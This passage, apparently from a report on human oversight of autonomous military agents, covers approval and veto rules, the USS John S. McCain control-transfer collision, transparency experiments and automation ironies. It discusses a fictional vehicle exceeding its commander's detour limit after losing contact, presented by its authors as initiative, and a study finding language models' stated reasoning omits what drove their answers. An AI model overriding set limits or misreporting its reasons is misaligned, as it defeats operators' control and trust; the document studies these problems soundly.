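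An agent needs a separate rule for when it loses contact with its operator. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by Barnes and colleagues, requires that if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.

Engineers also have to decide where in the system to put a limit. A language model may misinterpret a limit that appears only in its instructions, or lose track of it during a long task. If the flight controller instead blocks every route into the restricted airspace, the limit holds whatever the agent has planned. However, a limit enforced this way has to be measurable, which rules out instructions such as "don't scare it off".

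### Approval and veto

An operator may also want to approve or veto an action just before the agent takes it. The agent may need the operator's approval to act (operator in the loop), or it may act unless the operator vetoes it (operator on the loop). This difference matters most when time is short.

Suppose the frigate's radar picks up a fast, low contact that will arrive in 60 seconds. The software takes 10 seconds to label it an anti-ship missile. An interceptor must leave the ship at least 20 seconds before impact to work, so the warfare officer has 30 seconds to decide. Checking the label against the contact's track takes 15 seconds. If the officer starts at once, the two rules lead to the same result, because the officer decides with 15 seconds to spare and the system follows that decision.

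Choosing between approval and veto mostly means choosing what should happen when nobody decides in time. If the officer spends the first 20 seconds on the radio, for example, the check would finish five seconds too late. The ship would then not fire under an approval rule, so it would be hit if the contact is a missile. A veto rule would let the ship fire, killing the crew if the contact is a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

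That choice depends on the harm of each mistake and on how likely the label is to be right. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a missile, *S* the harm if the ship fails to fire at a real one, and *A* the harm if it shoots down something else. Firing by default does less expected harm when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, that is, when *p* > *A* ÷ (*S* + *A*).

The label has to be right more than half the time if the two harms are equal, and more than three-quarters of the time if shooting down the aircraft would be three times as bad. The same software's labels may be right often enough in the open ocean during a war but not in a strait full of airliners, so the rule may need to change as the ship moves. Barnes and colleagues describe veto-type missile defence, which the operator can override until a critical moment, after which it fires automatically.

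The *intervention window* is the time between the first sign that an agent is going wrong and the moment its action can no longer be stopped. In this example, if the missile label is wrong, the window is the 30 seconds between the label's appearance and the launch, and the radio call took up 20 of them. A designer who advertises a 30-second veto is assuming that the officer has nothing else to do. A veto also does nothing if the message cannot reach the agent. Approval can fail too, because pressing the button can become routine.

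Approval is harder to interpret when an agent can change its plan. If an officer approves a five-step plan at 05:00 and the agent changes the fourth step at 05:20, the system has to treat the change either as already approved or as a new request. It is safer to tie each approval to particular actions and the facts behind them, and to cancel it if either changes. An agent that revises its plan every few minutes would then produce a stream of requests, so the officer also needs to say which changes are too small to need new approval.

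### Changing who is in charge

Authority can also shift during the work. Barnes and colleagues distinguish the arrangements by who may start the shift. In *adaptive* systems, the software starts it when it detects an event, such as an emergency, or signs that the operator is overloaded. With *adjustable autonomy*, only the person may start it, for example by calling a play. In *mixed-initiative* systems, either may. For example, an unmanned vehicle might swerve to avoid a collision without waiting for permission, and its operator might take over to stop it firing on friendly troops.

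An overloaded operator may be too busy to hand tasks over, which is a reason to let the software take them over itself. But software that takes over a task because the operator seems overloaded may do so while the operator is in the middle of it. The usual safeguard is a contract that the operator sets up before the mission, stating whose decision prevails in which circumstances. This makes changes of authority predictable, though the operator still has to notice when they happen.

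Pilots who share an aircraft hand over control through a spoken exchange. One offers control, the other accepts it aloud, and the first confirms. Software can follow the same routine. One side offers control of a named function, the other accepts, and every console then shows who has control. If the other side does not accept, control stays where it was. Whoever takes control should also inherit the current settings, so that the transfer does not change what the machine is doing.

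Transferring control between an operator and an agent should normally require both to confirm, but an operator who needs to stop an agent in an emergency can't wait for its confirmation. A single, well-known control should return authority to the operator at once. The design must keep operators from confusing this emergency takeover with an ordinary transfer.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

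Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. Sailors could steer the ship from several stations, and the people on the bridge lost track of which one was in control. No autonomous agent was involved. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* trace the events almost to the second.

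At about 05:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the throttles, and ordered throttle control moved to the neighbouring station, the lee helm. Nobody had discussed this change beforehand. At 05:20:39 the lee helm also took control of the steering, which nobody had ordered. The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder against the current. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman, whose controls no longer had any effect, reported a loss of steering.

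The steering gear worked throughout, but the crew responded as if it had broken down. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the sailor at the lee helm had not linked the throttles of the two propeller shafts and slowed only the left one. The right shaft kept turning the ship to the left for more than a minute. Steering control passed to a third station near the stern, back to the helm, and then to the stern again, which was the fifth transfer in less than three minutes. A sailor at the stern had taken control without checking the rudder setting there, which was 33 degrees left. The tanker's bow struck the ship at 05:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after the first transfer. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

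The US Navy's summary of causes lists the crew's mistakes, poor knowledge of the system and failure to follow the navigation rules. The Navy also said that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the second-in-command, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency. Several of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with different steering controls.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates American transport accidents, also put inadequate oversight and training first, but it wrote more about the equipment. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the unintended transfer partly to "backup manual" mode, which the captain had ordered 43 minutes earlier. This mode removed a safeguard and let one station take the steering without the other's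 consent. The board also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely and that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control (full findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker).

The console also had an emergency override button. The board found that pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. The magazine Professional Mariner reports that the crew misunderstood what the button was for. One party could make an ordinary transfer of control alone, but the crew did not know how to use the emergency takeover.

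Better training would have helped, but other crews have been confused in similar ways. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* collects such cases. On one ship leaving a pier, the stern station still had control of the steering after the previous day's checks. When the bridge raised the alarm, the sailor at the stern station pressed the switches, meaning to take control, but gave it back to the bridge. On another ship, a helmsman starting a watch assumed that the autopilot was on when the ship was in hand steering. The ship wandered about 40 degrees off its track, towards a tug and its tow. The Navy has more than 20 kinds of ship control console, so a sailor with experience on one may not be competent on another.

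The safety board recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, that crews get written procedures for every transfer, and that helmsmen demonstrate each transfer before they qualify. It also asked the Navy to apply an established human factors standard for ship design when it modernises such systems. These recommendations also apply to control rooms with agents, where confusion over who has control is likely to be worse. The helmsman and the lee helmsman sat side by side and could have looked at each other's screens, but operators can't see that an agent has taken over a task unless the display shows it. The display should show who controls each function separately, since control of the McCain's steering and its two shafts moved between stations at different moments.

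### Letting the agent decide who decides

A morally sensitive decision can trigger a handover, as can an emergency or an overloaded operator. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested dynamic task allocation, in which an agent passes such decisions to a person. They recruited 72 participants, mostly young graduates, through their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other, in tasks of up to 15 minutes to find and rescue people in a building with 14 offices. Participants faced decisions such as whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone critically injured.

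The agents needed a number for moral sensitivity. The researchers asked expert firefighters in Rotterdam which features of a situation mattered, had 54 people rate described situations, and fitted a formula to the ratings for each type of decision. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim, it was

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*.

Here *R* is the number of minutes the building can still burn before it collapses. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a dangerous temperature and a distant victim, the result is 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 6. Oddly, the last term makes a case slightly less sensitive when the victim is near the fire.

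The two agents differed only in their thresholds. One handed the participant every decision that scored above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0, so the first would hand over the rescue decision and the second would keep it. The raters' comfort with a machine making the decision had turned negative at a score of 4.2, roughly midway between the two thresholds. Participants could overrule any allocation, either by taking a decision from the agent or by giving one back to it.

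Every allocation came with a message giving the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. Each participant saw one of three types of message. One gave only this information, another added how much each feature had contributed to the score, and the third instead added the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The researchers measured trust and agreement with questionnaires, counted how often participants overruled an allocation, and combined five measures into a score for meaningful human control.

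The less autonomous agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous one 19%. Participants considered the less autonomous agent more morally trustworthy, though no more capable, and overruled it less often. The control score was slightly higher for that agent, at about 51 out of 100 against 47. Explaining consequences led participants to take more decisions for themselves, particularly sensitive ones that the more autonomous agent had kept. The explanations had no detectable effect on trust or the control score. Neither the threshold nor the explanations detectably changed the share of victims rescued.

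Participants seldom used their power to overrule the agent, which should worry a designer who relies on the operator to step in. If 4.2 is the right dividing line, they should have taken back every decision at or above 4.2 that the more autonomous agent kept, but on average they took back 27%. The dividing line is based on people's comfort rather than a correct answer, so leaving some of the remaining 73% to the agent may have been sensible. Even so, the power to overrule the agent brought far fewer sensitive decisions to a person than a lower threshold would have. The lower threshold also had a drawback, because measures of how well participants kept an overview and coped with time pressure more often held down the control score with the less autonomous agent.

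Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy, but the stated preferences only weakly support this. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the agents differed, and 22 of those, under a third of the whole group, preferred the less autonomous one. The figures for moral trust and overruling are better evidence because they come from all 72 participants. Nearly half the participants missed a difference between 71% and 19%, which also suggests that an operator might not notice if an update changed an agent's threshold.

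Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, later designed a system for firefighting robots that works differently. The robot proposes intermediate destinations and explains them while already driving towards them. The human's role is therefore closer to a veto than to an approval. Each proposal covers a single stretch of the route, so a mistake need not last long.

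### Command in place of control

All these arrangements work only if the agent can reach a person. Hepworth and colleagues argue that military agents will often have to work without such contact, and that people should therefore exercise *meaningful human command* over them. They model this on *mission command*, a command philosophy with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, how much risk to accept and what limits to observe, and lets them choose the method.

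They argue that an enemy can jam a link that has to stay open, and that if a person must follow each step, the agent loses the speed that made it worth having. They also argue that armed forces already assign responsibility through command, without expecting a general to supervise every act. A commander of agents would be responsible in the same way, within limits that others have tested and certified.

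They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle. Its console presents three courses of action. The commander picks a partly covered track and gives a spoken order: put concealment before speed, report back if the risk of detection rises above normal, and "notify me with a recommendation" if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle gives a back-brief and leaves. When its wheels raise too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails to get through and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

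Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the initiative of a good subordinate, but the order was ambiguous. "Notify me" could mean inform me and carry on, or wait for my answer, and the commander had not said what to do if the link failed. Elsewhere in the story, the 5% is a limit on what the vehicle may decide alone. The vehicle put the mission's purpose above that limit, and this turned out well because the story was written that way. If the detour had led past an enemy position, the same reasoning would have looked like disobedience. A limit that an agent can override when it loses contact also offers the least protection when nobody can correct the agent.

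Mission command does not work without *shared understanding*. A human subordinate has had years of the same training as the commander and can guess which limits are firm. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed whether armed robots could meet the principles of mission command, and answered "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "Yes", though by shared understanding they mean only "functional confidence", and by initiative only initiative within set bounds. They keep his "No" for mutual trust, because the vehicle can't trust anyone.

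They base the new ratings on recent progress in AI and on their own story, which clarifies what they mean by understanding but isn't evidence that a machine has it. They concede that researchers have measured understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has yet defined the machine's understanding, let alone measured it. The upgrade is therefore premature as a general claim, but a narrower claim could be tested. Before a mission, evaluators could give the agent orders with gaps and conflicts like the one about the detour, and compare its choices with what the commander would have wanted.

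*Accountability* is the harder objection. Hepworth and colleagues deny that agents create a gap in responsibility, because people always decide to build, approve and send them. They would secure accountability at the level of the whole military unit, through its rules and procedures, rather than rely on one person's ability to intervene. Somebody is always involved, but mission command holds subordinates to account for how they use their freedom. A lieutenant who ignores a limit has to explain why and may face discipline, and knowing this makes lieutenants careful. No such consequences apply to the vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues also consider machines well suited to accepting risk, but although the vehicle can calculate the risk of a detour, the wounded soldier bears it.

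The commander has to answer for a choice that no person made. That is fair if the commander could have foreseen the choice, but much less fair if the vehicle's certificate gave no reason to expect it. Making the unit accountable instead does not solve this unless someone records, before the mission, who certified the vehicle for such journeys, who judged that this journey fell within the certificate and who set the limits. Without those names, accountability at unit level could easily mean that nobody is held responsible.

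An earlier version of meaningful human command, which Devitt proposed in 2023, requires less of the machine. It draws on advance directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. A commander would authorise well-defined actions in advance for a range of situations, including a lost link. The order to the vehicle might then have included a line such as "if you cannot reach me for two minutes, accept a detour of up to 10%, and beyond that stop under cover". This would have covered the fallen tree. The vehicle would still need a default for obstacles nobody had imagined, and stopping under cover may be the worst option with a dying soldier aboard.

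## Showing operators what an agent is doing and why

In the evacuation story, the commander learned of the detour when the vehicle was already on it. Even with a working link, the commander could not have judged the change without also being told about the fallen tree and the likely delay. *Transparency* is what an agent shows of its actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. If an agent shows too little, operators approve plans blindly, but if it shows too much, they may not have time to read it all.

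### Three levels of transparency

The best-known guide to what an agent should show operators is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It sets out what an agent would have to display to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's goal, its current state and its current or proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers its predicted outcomes, the plan's likelihood of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

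Suppose a frigate's warfare officer has sent a drone to film a small boat, and the agent flying the drone changes its route. The three levels might produce these messages:

- Level 1: "Drone 2 is turning south to go round Area K. Task unchanged: film the boat."
- Level 2: "A friendly helicopter entered Area K at 05:20. The northern way round is shorter, but headwinds there would break your fuel limit."
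- Level 3: "Arrival between 05:40 and 05:44, about six minutes late. Last sighting of the boat: 05:23, so its position is uncertain. If it holds its course, it will be 4 km from the tanker when the drone arrives."

The first message is enough for an officer who only wants to know that the drone has not malfunctioned. The second is useful to an officer who has just heard on the radio that the helicopter has left, because they can now cancel the detour. The third shows that the delay matters, so the officer may decide to send another drone as well.

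Chen and colleagues do not require each level to include the ones below it. They suggest that an operator who is short of time might need only the action and the expected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, pointed out that nobody had tested this.

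Displays can convey some of this graphically. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, the size of each drone's icon on the map shows how soon it could reach the target, and a faint icon means the drone is poorly equipped for the job. An officer can then see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest drone.

Uncertainty is harder to display, because people are bad at reading probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers, and special training for extreme values. They also advise designers to present military outcomes as chances of success, since people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. This advice is questionable when the agent is recommending its own plan. "A 90% chance of getting the drone back" and "a 10% chance of losing it"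 mean the same thing, and a designer who shows only one is influencing the officer's decision.

Chen and colleagues expect a good display to make operators trust an unreliable agent less. Transparency should therefore be judged by whether operators' trust more closely matches the agent's reliability. If operators accept more of the right advice without also rejecting more of the wrong advice, they may just be accepting more advice overall.

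### Experiments with several vehicles

The Army laboratory and its partners tested the model in a simulated base defence. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had college students direct unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles with help from a planning agent. For each mission the agent offered a preferred plan, A, and an alternative, B. The students chose between them by weighing the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities against incoming messages, such as patrol reports and the commander's wishes. Each student completed 24 missions, eight with each type of display. Plan A was the right choice in about five missions out of eight.

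| What the display showed | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan only (level 1) | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it (levels 1 and 2) | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and predictions with their uncertainty (all three levels) | 89% | 81% |

These rates, from Bhaskara's account, work out to about 68% correct choices with the plan only, 80% with reasons and 86% with all three levels. Always accepting plan A would have been right in 63% of missions, so the students' own judgment added very little when they saw only the plan.

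Showing reasons made students better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Adding a third level of information further improved their rejection of bad plans but made no reliable difference to their acceptance of good ones. The extra information included statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which may have given students something specific to check. The researchers found no difference between the displays in response time or in workload, measured by NASA-TLX.

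A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), students again did best with everything on screen and reported no extra workload, but they took significantly longer to decide. There was no such delay in the first experiment, and the interface had changed only slightly between the two. Bhaskara, who had only an early report of the follow-up, noted that the report lacked statistics on how well students had used the advice.

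In a third experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasoning better, and were better at predicting what it would do, when the display included the robot's predictions, but adding uncertainty brought no further gain. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to find out in which settings and formats showing uncertainty helps. One possible reason for the conflict is that the students in the base defence had to accept or reject a plan, while the people watching the robot had no decision to make with the extra information.

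### Where transparency helped and where it did not

A wider review also suggests that the operator's role matters. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experimental studies, about half of them military. In six studies, people responded to an agent's proposals; in five, they supervised an agent and could step in; and in six, they only watched. The review found that transparency had promising effects on awareness and performance in the first two roles, without adding workload, but less benefit for people who only watched.

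Workload rose in only two of the studies. In one, the increase came mainly from the "physical demand" item of NASA-TLX, and the researchers attributed this increase to the extra reading.

The most realistic evidence in the review comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear plant operators. Among other additions, the displays in the first two showed the automation's activity beside the pumps and valves it controlled. Operators reported less workload and responded faster to faults. In the third, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. The operators did no better at completing the start-up, noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks of their own. The agent and the displays changed together, so the experiments can't show which caused the worse results. Still, a frigate's designers would have grounds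 to show the drone's new route and the reason for it on the tactical map, where the officer is already looking, instead of on a separate "agent status" screen.

Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, mostly students or members of the public, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. All of them compared less information with more, so none could test the idea of showing levels 1 and 3 without level 2. In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested people with relevant expertise, asking 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in this kind of work but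 not mental workload.

In a troubling result from a University of Western Australia laboratory, a fuller display of how software reached its advice made students readier to agree with it but no better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had 73 students choose between two unmanned vehicles on 150 missions, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle, so a careful student could see, for example, that it had overlooked the rain. Students accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one.

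Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates these two effects. Let *H* be the share of correct recommendations that an operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means the operator is better at telling right advice from wrong. A more negative *c* means the operator is more inclined to accept whatever the software recommends. In the experiment, average *c* went from −0.30 to −0.48, with no detectable change in *d′*. This is roughly equivalent to an operator going from accepting 88% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice to accepting 92% and 33%.

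With advice that is right 80% of the time, the second operator would make about 87 correct choices in 100 missions, compared with 85 for the first. The second would also accept about seven wrong recommendations instead of six. The second operator's results are better if all mistakes are equally serious, but worse if accepting a wrong recommendation means firing on a fishing boat.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the fuller display again made students accept more of the correct advice. Across the two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that it shortened decision times but did not improve accuracy. When they pooled all their experiments with this task, however, the fuller display improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. The pooled result deserves more weight than the two experiments alone, but it comes from one laboratory and one task. Tatasciore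 and colleagues also cite earlier findings that transparency did not offset the harm done by time pressure or by other tasks that needed attention at the same time, both of which are present in an operations room during an emergency.

### How a good explanation can mislead

So far, "reasons" has covered both transparency and explanation. Verhagen defines transparency as disclosing information and explanation as clarifying it. A display that marks the helicopter's position and the drone's fuel limit on the map is transparent. If the officer then asks why the drone didn't go north, the answer is an explanation.

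Disclosure and explanation also tend to differ in timing. Officers can use what a display shows while the drone is still turning. An explanation often comes after the choice, when the agent can select the reasons that make that choice look sensible. The explanation may help with an inquiry or training but come too late to prevent a mistake.

A fluent explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions using a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether or not the answers were correct. The study did not involve combat, but the task is close to what an officer does when an agent labels a contact and gives a paragraph in support.

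In a series of experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a military convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw both the reason and how long ago the report of it had arrived. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the reason alone. Adding the age of the report raised acceptance of wrong suggestions to about the same level as giving no reason. Participants may not have known what to make of an hour-old report of fog, even though the age of a report should help in judging it. The two groups that did worse also reported more trust in the agent, so designers relying only on a trust questionnaire would have chosen the wrong displays.

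Some explanations help people judge an agent's advice. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, described by Barnes and colleagues, a robot explained the basis of its decisions, which helped people reject its mistakes and use its good advice, even when the robot was not very capable. Designers should therefore check whether each sentence in an explanation would read differently if the advice were wrong. For example, "Helicopter in Area K, reported 05:20" would, because the officer can check it, whereas "Route south recommended for safety" would not.

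The usual first remedy for over-reliance is to show uncertainty, but the form matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports that stating the agent's confidence in its recommendation did not help in the same kind of vehicle task that Tatasciore and colleagues used. Mercado's students, who did benefit, saw which factor was uncertain. An officer who reads "Position of the boat is 19 minutes old" knows what to check with another sensor, while one who reads "Confidence 82%" can only accept or doubt the recommendation. This is a likely explanation for the different results, but no experiment here compared the two forms directly.

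A second remedy is to show the evidence against the advice. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. Designers could require an agent that labels an aircraft hostile to list any evidence against that label, such as a climb or a matching flight plan, in the same type size as the evidence for it. If the agent lists something every time, however trivial, officers will soon stop reading the list.

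Designers can also let operators ask for more detail. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments, expecting that people who chose to see the fuller display would read it more carefully. The students chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, they mostly did so when a mission looked difficult, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. About a sixth of the students in the first experiment and a quarter in the second never asked for it. Having the choice did not improve their use of the advice compared with a fixed display, and in the first experiment it raised their workload. Operators often don't know when they are about to make a mistake, so anything essential for catching one has to be on screen from the start. Showing information on request is better suited to detail that would otherwise clutter the display.

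### When the agent is a language model

The agents in the vehicle experiments followed scripts. Each made a single recommendation from a short list of factors, and the experimenters knew exactly how it was produced. An agent built on a language model may take dozens of steps to answer one request, and it logs every search, tool call and intermediate conclusion. Richard and colleagues write that each output becomes the next input, so an early misreading can affect everything after it. They argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation to other agents make the system harder for operators to understand and add to the work of supervising it. They leave it to later research to determine how well people can supervise such agents, since that requires experiments with operators.

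Showing the whole log is transparent only in a legal sense, because an officer with two minutes can't read 60 steps, and the one that matters may be a database query that returned nothing. Zou (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, gives some guidance on what to display prominently, based on a survey of air traffic controllers and drone experts. When a drone traffic system was working normally, respondents generally preferred transparency about the operation to transparency about the engineering. They considered transparency especially necessary when the automation fails. For the rerouted drone, the main display would show the three short messages, each linked to the steps behind it, and engineers would have the log.

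The agent is the obvious candidate to write those messages, but using it for level 1 is an avoidable risk. Ordinary software can read the drone's new waypoints from the flight controller and report what the drone is doing, without relying on the model's account of what it ordered. Level 3 messages can be based partly on a separate calculation of fuel and arrival time.

Level 2 is harder, because the reason for the choice lies inside the model. Bhaskara notes that in Mercado's experiment the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Designers can't assume this of a language model, because its account of its reasons is more generated text, which may not match what caused its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answer into test questions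 and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old and the figures will differ for newer ones, but the experiment shows that a detailed and sensible account can leave out what decided the answer.

A display should therefore label such text as the agent's stated reason and put the underlying data beside it. Engineers can also test the reason. If the agent gives the helicopter as its reason for going south, they can delete the helicopter report and rerun the planning step several times, since the same request may produce different plans. If the drone still goes south in most runs, the helicopter was not the reason for the route. This test is too slow for an officer on watch, but during trials it would show how often the agent's stated reasons are correct,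 and for which kinds of decision. Operators could use a simpler version, such as asking which route the agent would choose if Area K were clear. Chen and colleagues listed "what if" comparisons of this kind among the features of a transparent interface.

Agents that keep notes between tasks can also mistake their earlier guesses for reported facts. Suppose that at 03:00 the agent sees a slow contact near two trawlers and writes "contact 4127: fishing boat" in its memory. At 05:00 the next watch asks which contacts could threaten the tanker. The agent reads its note and leaves the boat out of its answer. It had guessed the label from the boat's speed and the nearby trawlers, but the note doesn't show this, so it looks the same as a lookout's report. If the officer asks for evidence, the agent may cite the note, using the guess as evidence for itself.

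The agent's memory should therefore record, with each item, whether a sensor measured it, a person reported it or the agent inferred it, along with the time and the supporting data. The tactical display can then draw inferred labels differently, perhaps with a dashed outline. The software can also withdraw an inference when the data no longer support it. If contact 4127 speeds up to 25 knots, the software should withdraw the label "fishing boat" and show the officer that it has done so.

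## Workload, lost attention and how many agents one person can supervise

A withdrawn label helps only if the officer notices it, and the officer has less reason to look when the agent is more reliable. If the agent mislabels one contact in 1,000 and an officer handles 100 contacts in a watch, the officer will meet one mistake every ten watches on average. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe this as the "automation conundrum", in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable.

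### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation changes the operator's job in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators with every task they couldn't automate. They also give operators the new task of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

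Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot can hold a drone level as ice builds up on one wing, until the control surfaces reach their limit and the drone rolls over.

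Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge also worried that the supervisors of the time were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

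Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", a description that closely fits an officer reviewing a language model's plan.

### The cost of more automation

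Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995 by having participants choose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The system's authority varied from none to full control. When it failed and participants had to choose alone, those who had relied on it took longer to decide, and the delays were associated with poor situation awareness. Participants under full automation had noticed the information on the screen but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants watching the system work out the answer instead of doing it themselves. Situation awareness suffered less when participants kept more control.

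In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared higher with lower degrees of automation. Because the experiments used different measures, the three ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's *τ*, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

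| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

Higher degrees of automation improved routine work and tended to reduce workload, though the workload result was borderline. They also reduced operators' awareness and made recovery worse. The correlations show how consistent these effects are but not how large, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds an operator would lose.

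The trade-off was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. The recovery figure is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic with an aid that handled 24 potential collisions correctly and missed six. For half the students, the aid only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging routes. For the other half, it automatically moved one of the aircraft out of the way. The second group resolved about as many of the missed potential collisions as the first, but took 12.1 seconds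 longer to do so. The first group raised more false alarms.

Griffiths and colleagues found signs that high workload, rather than boredom, slows recovery. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Tiredness also made misses more likely. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had found no effect of workload and had linked rising trust to slower recovery, whereas the new experiment linked it to better recovery. Software that adjusts its own authority to the operator's reported state would therefore be based on inconsistent findings.

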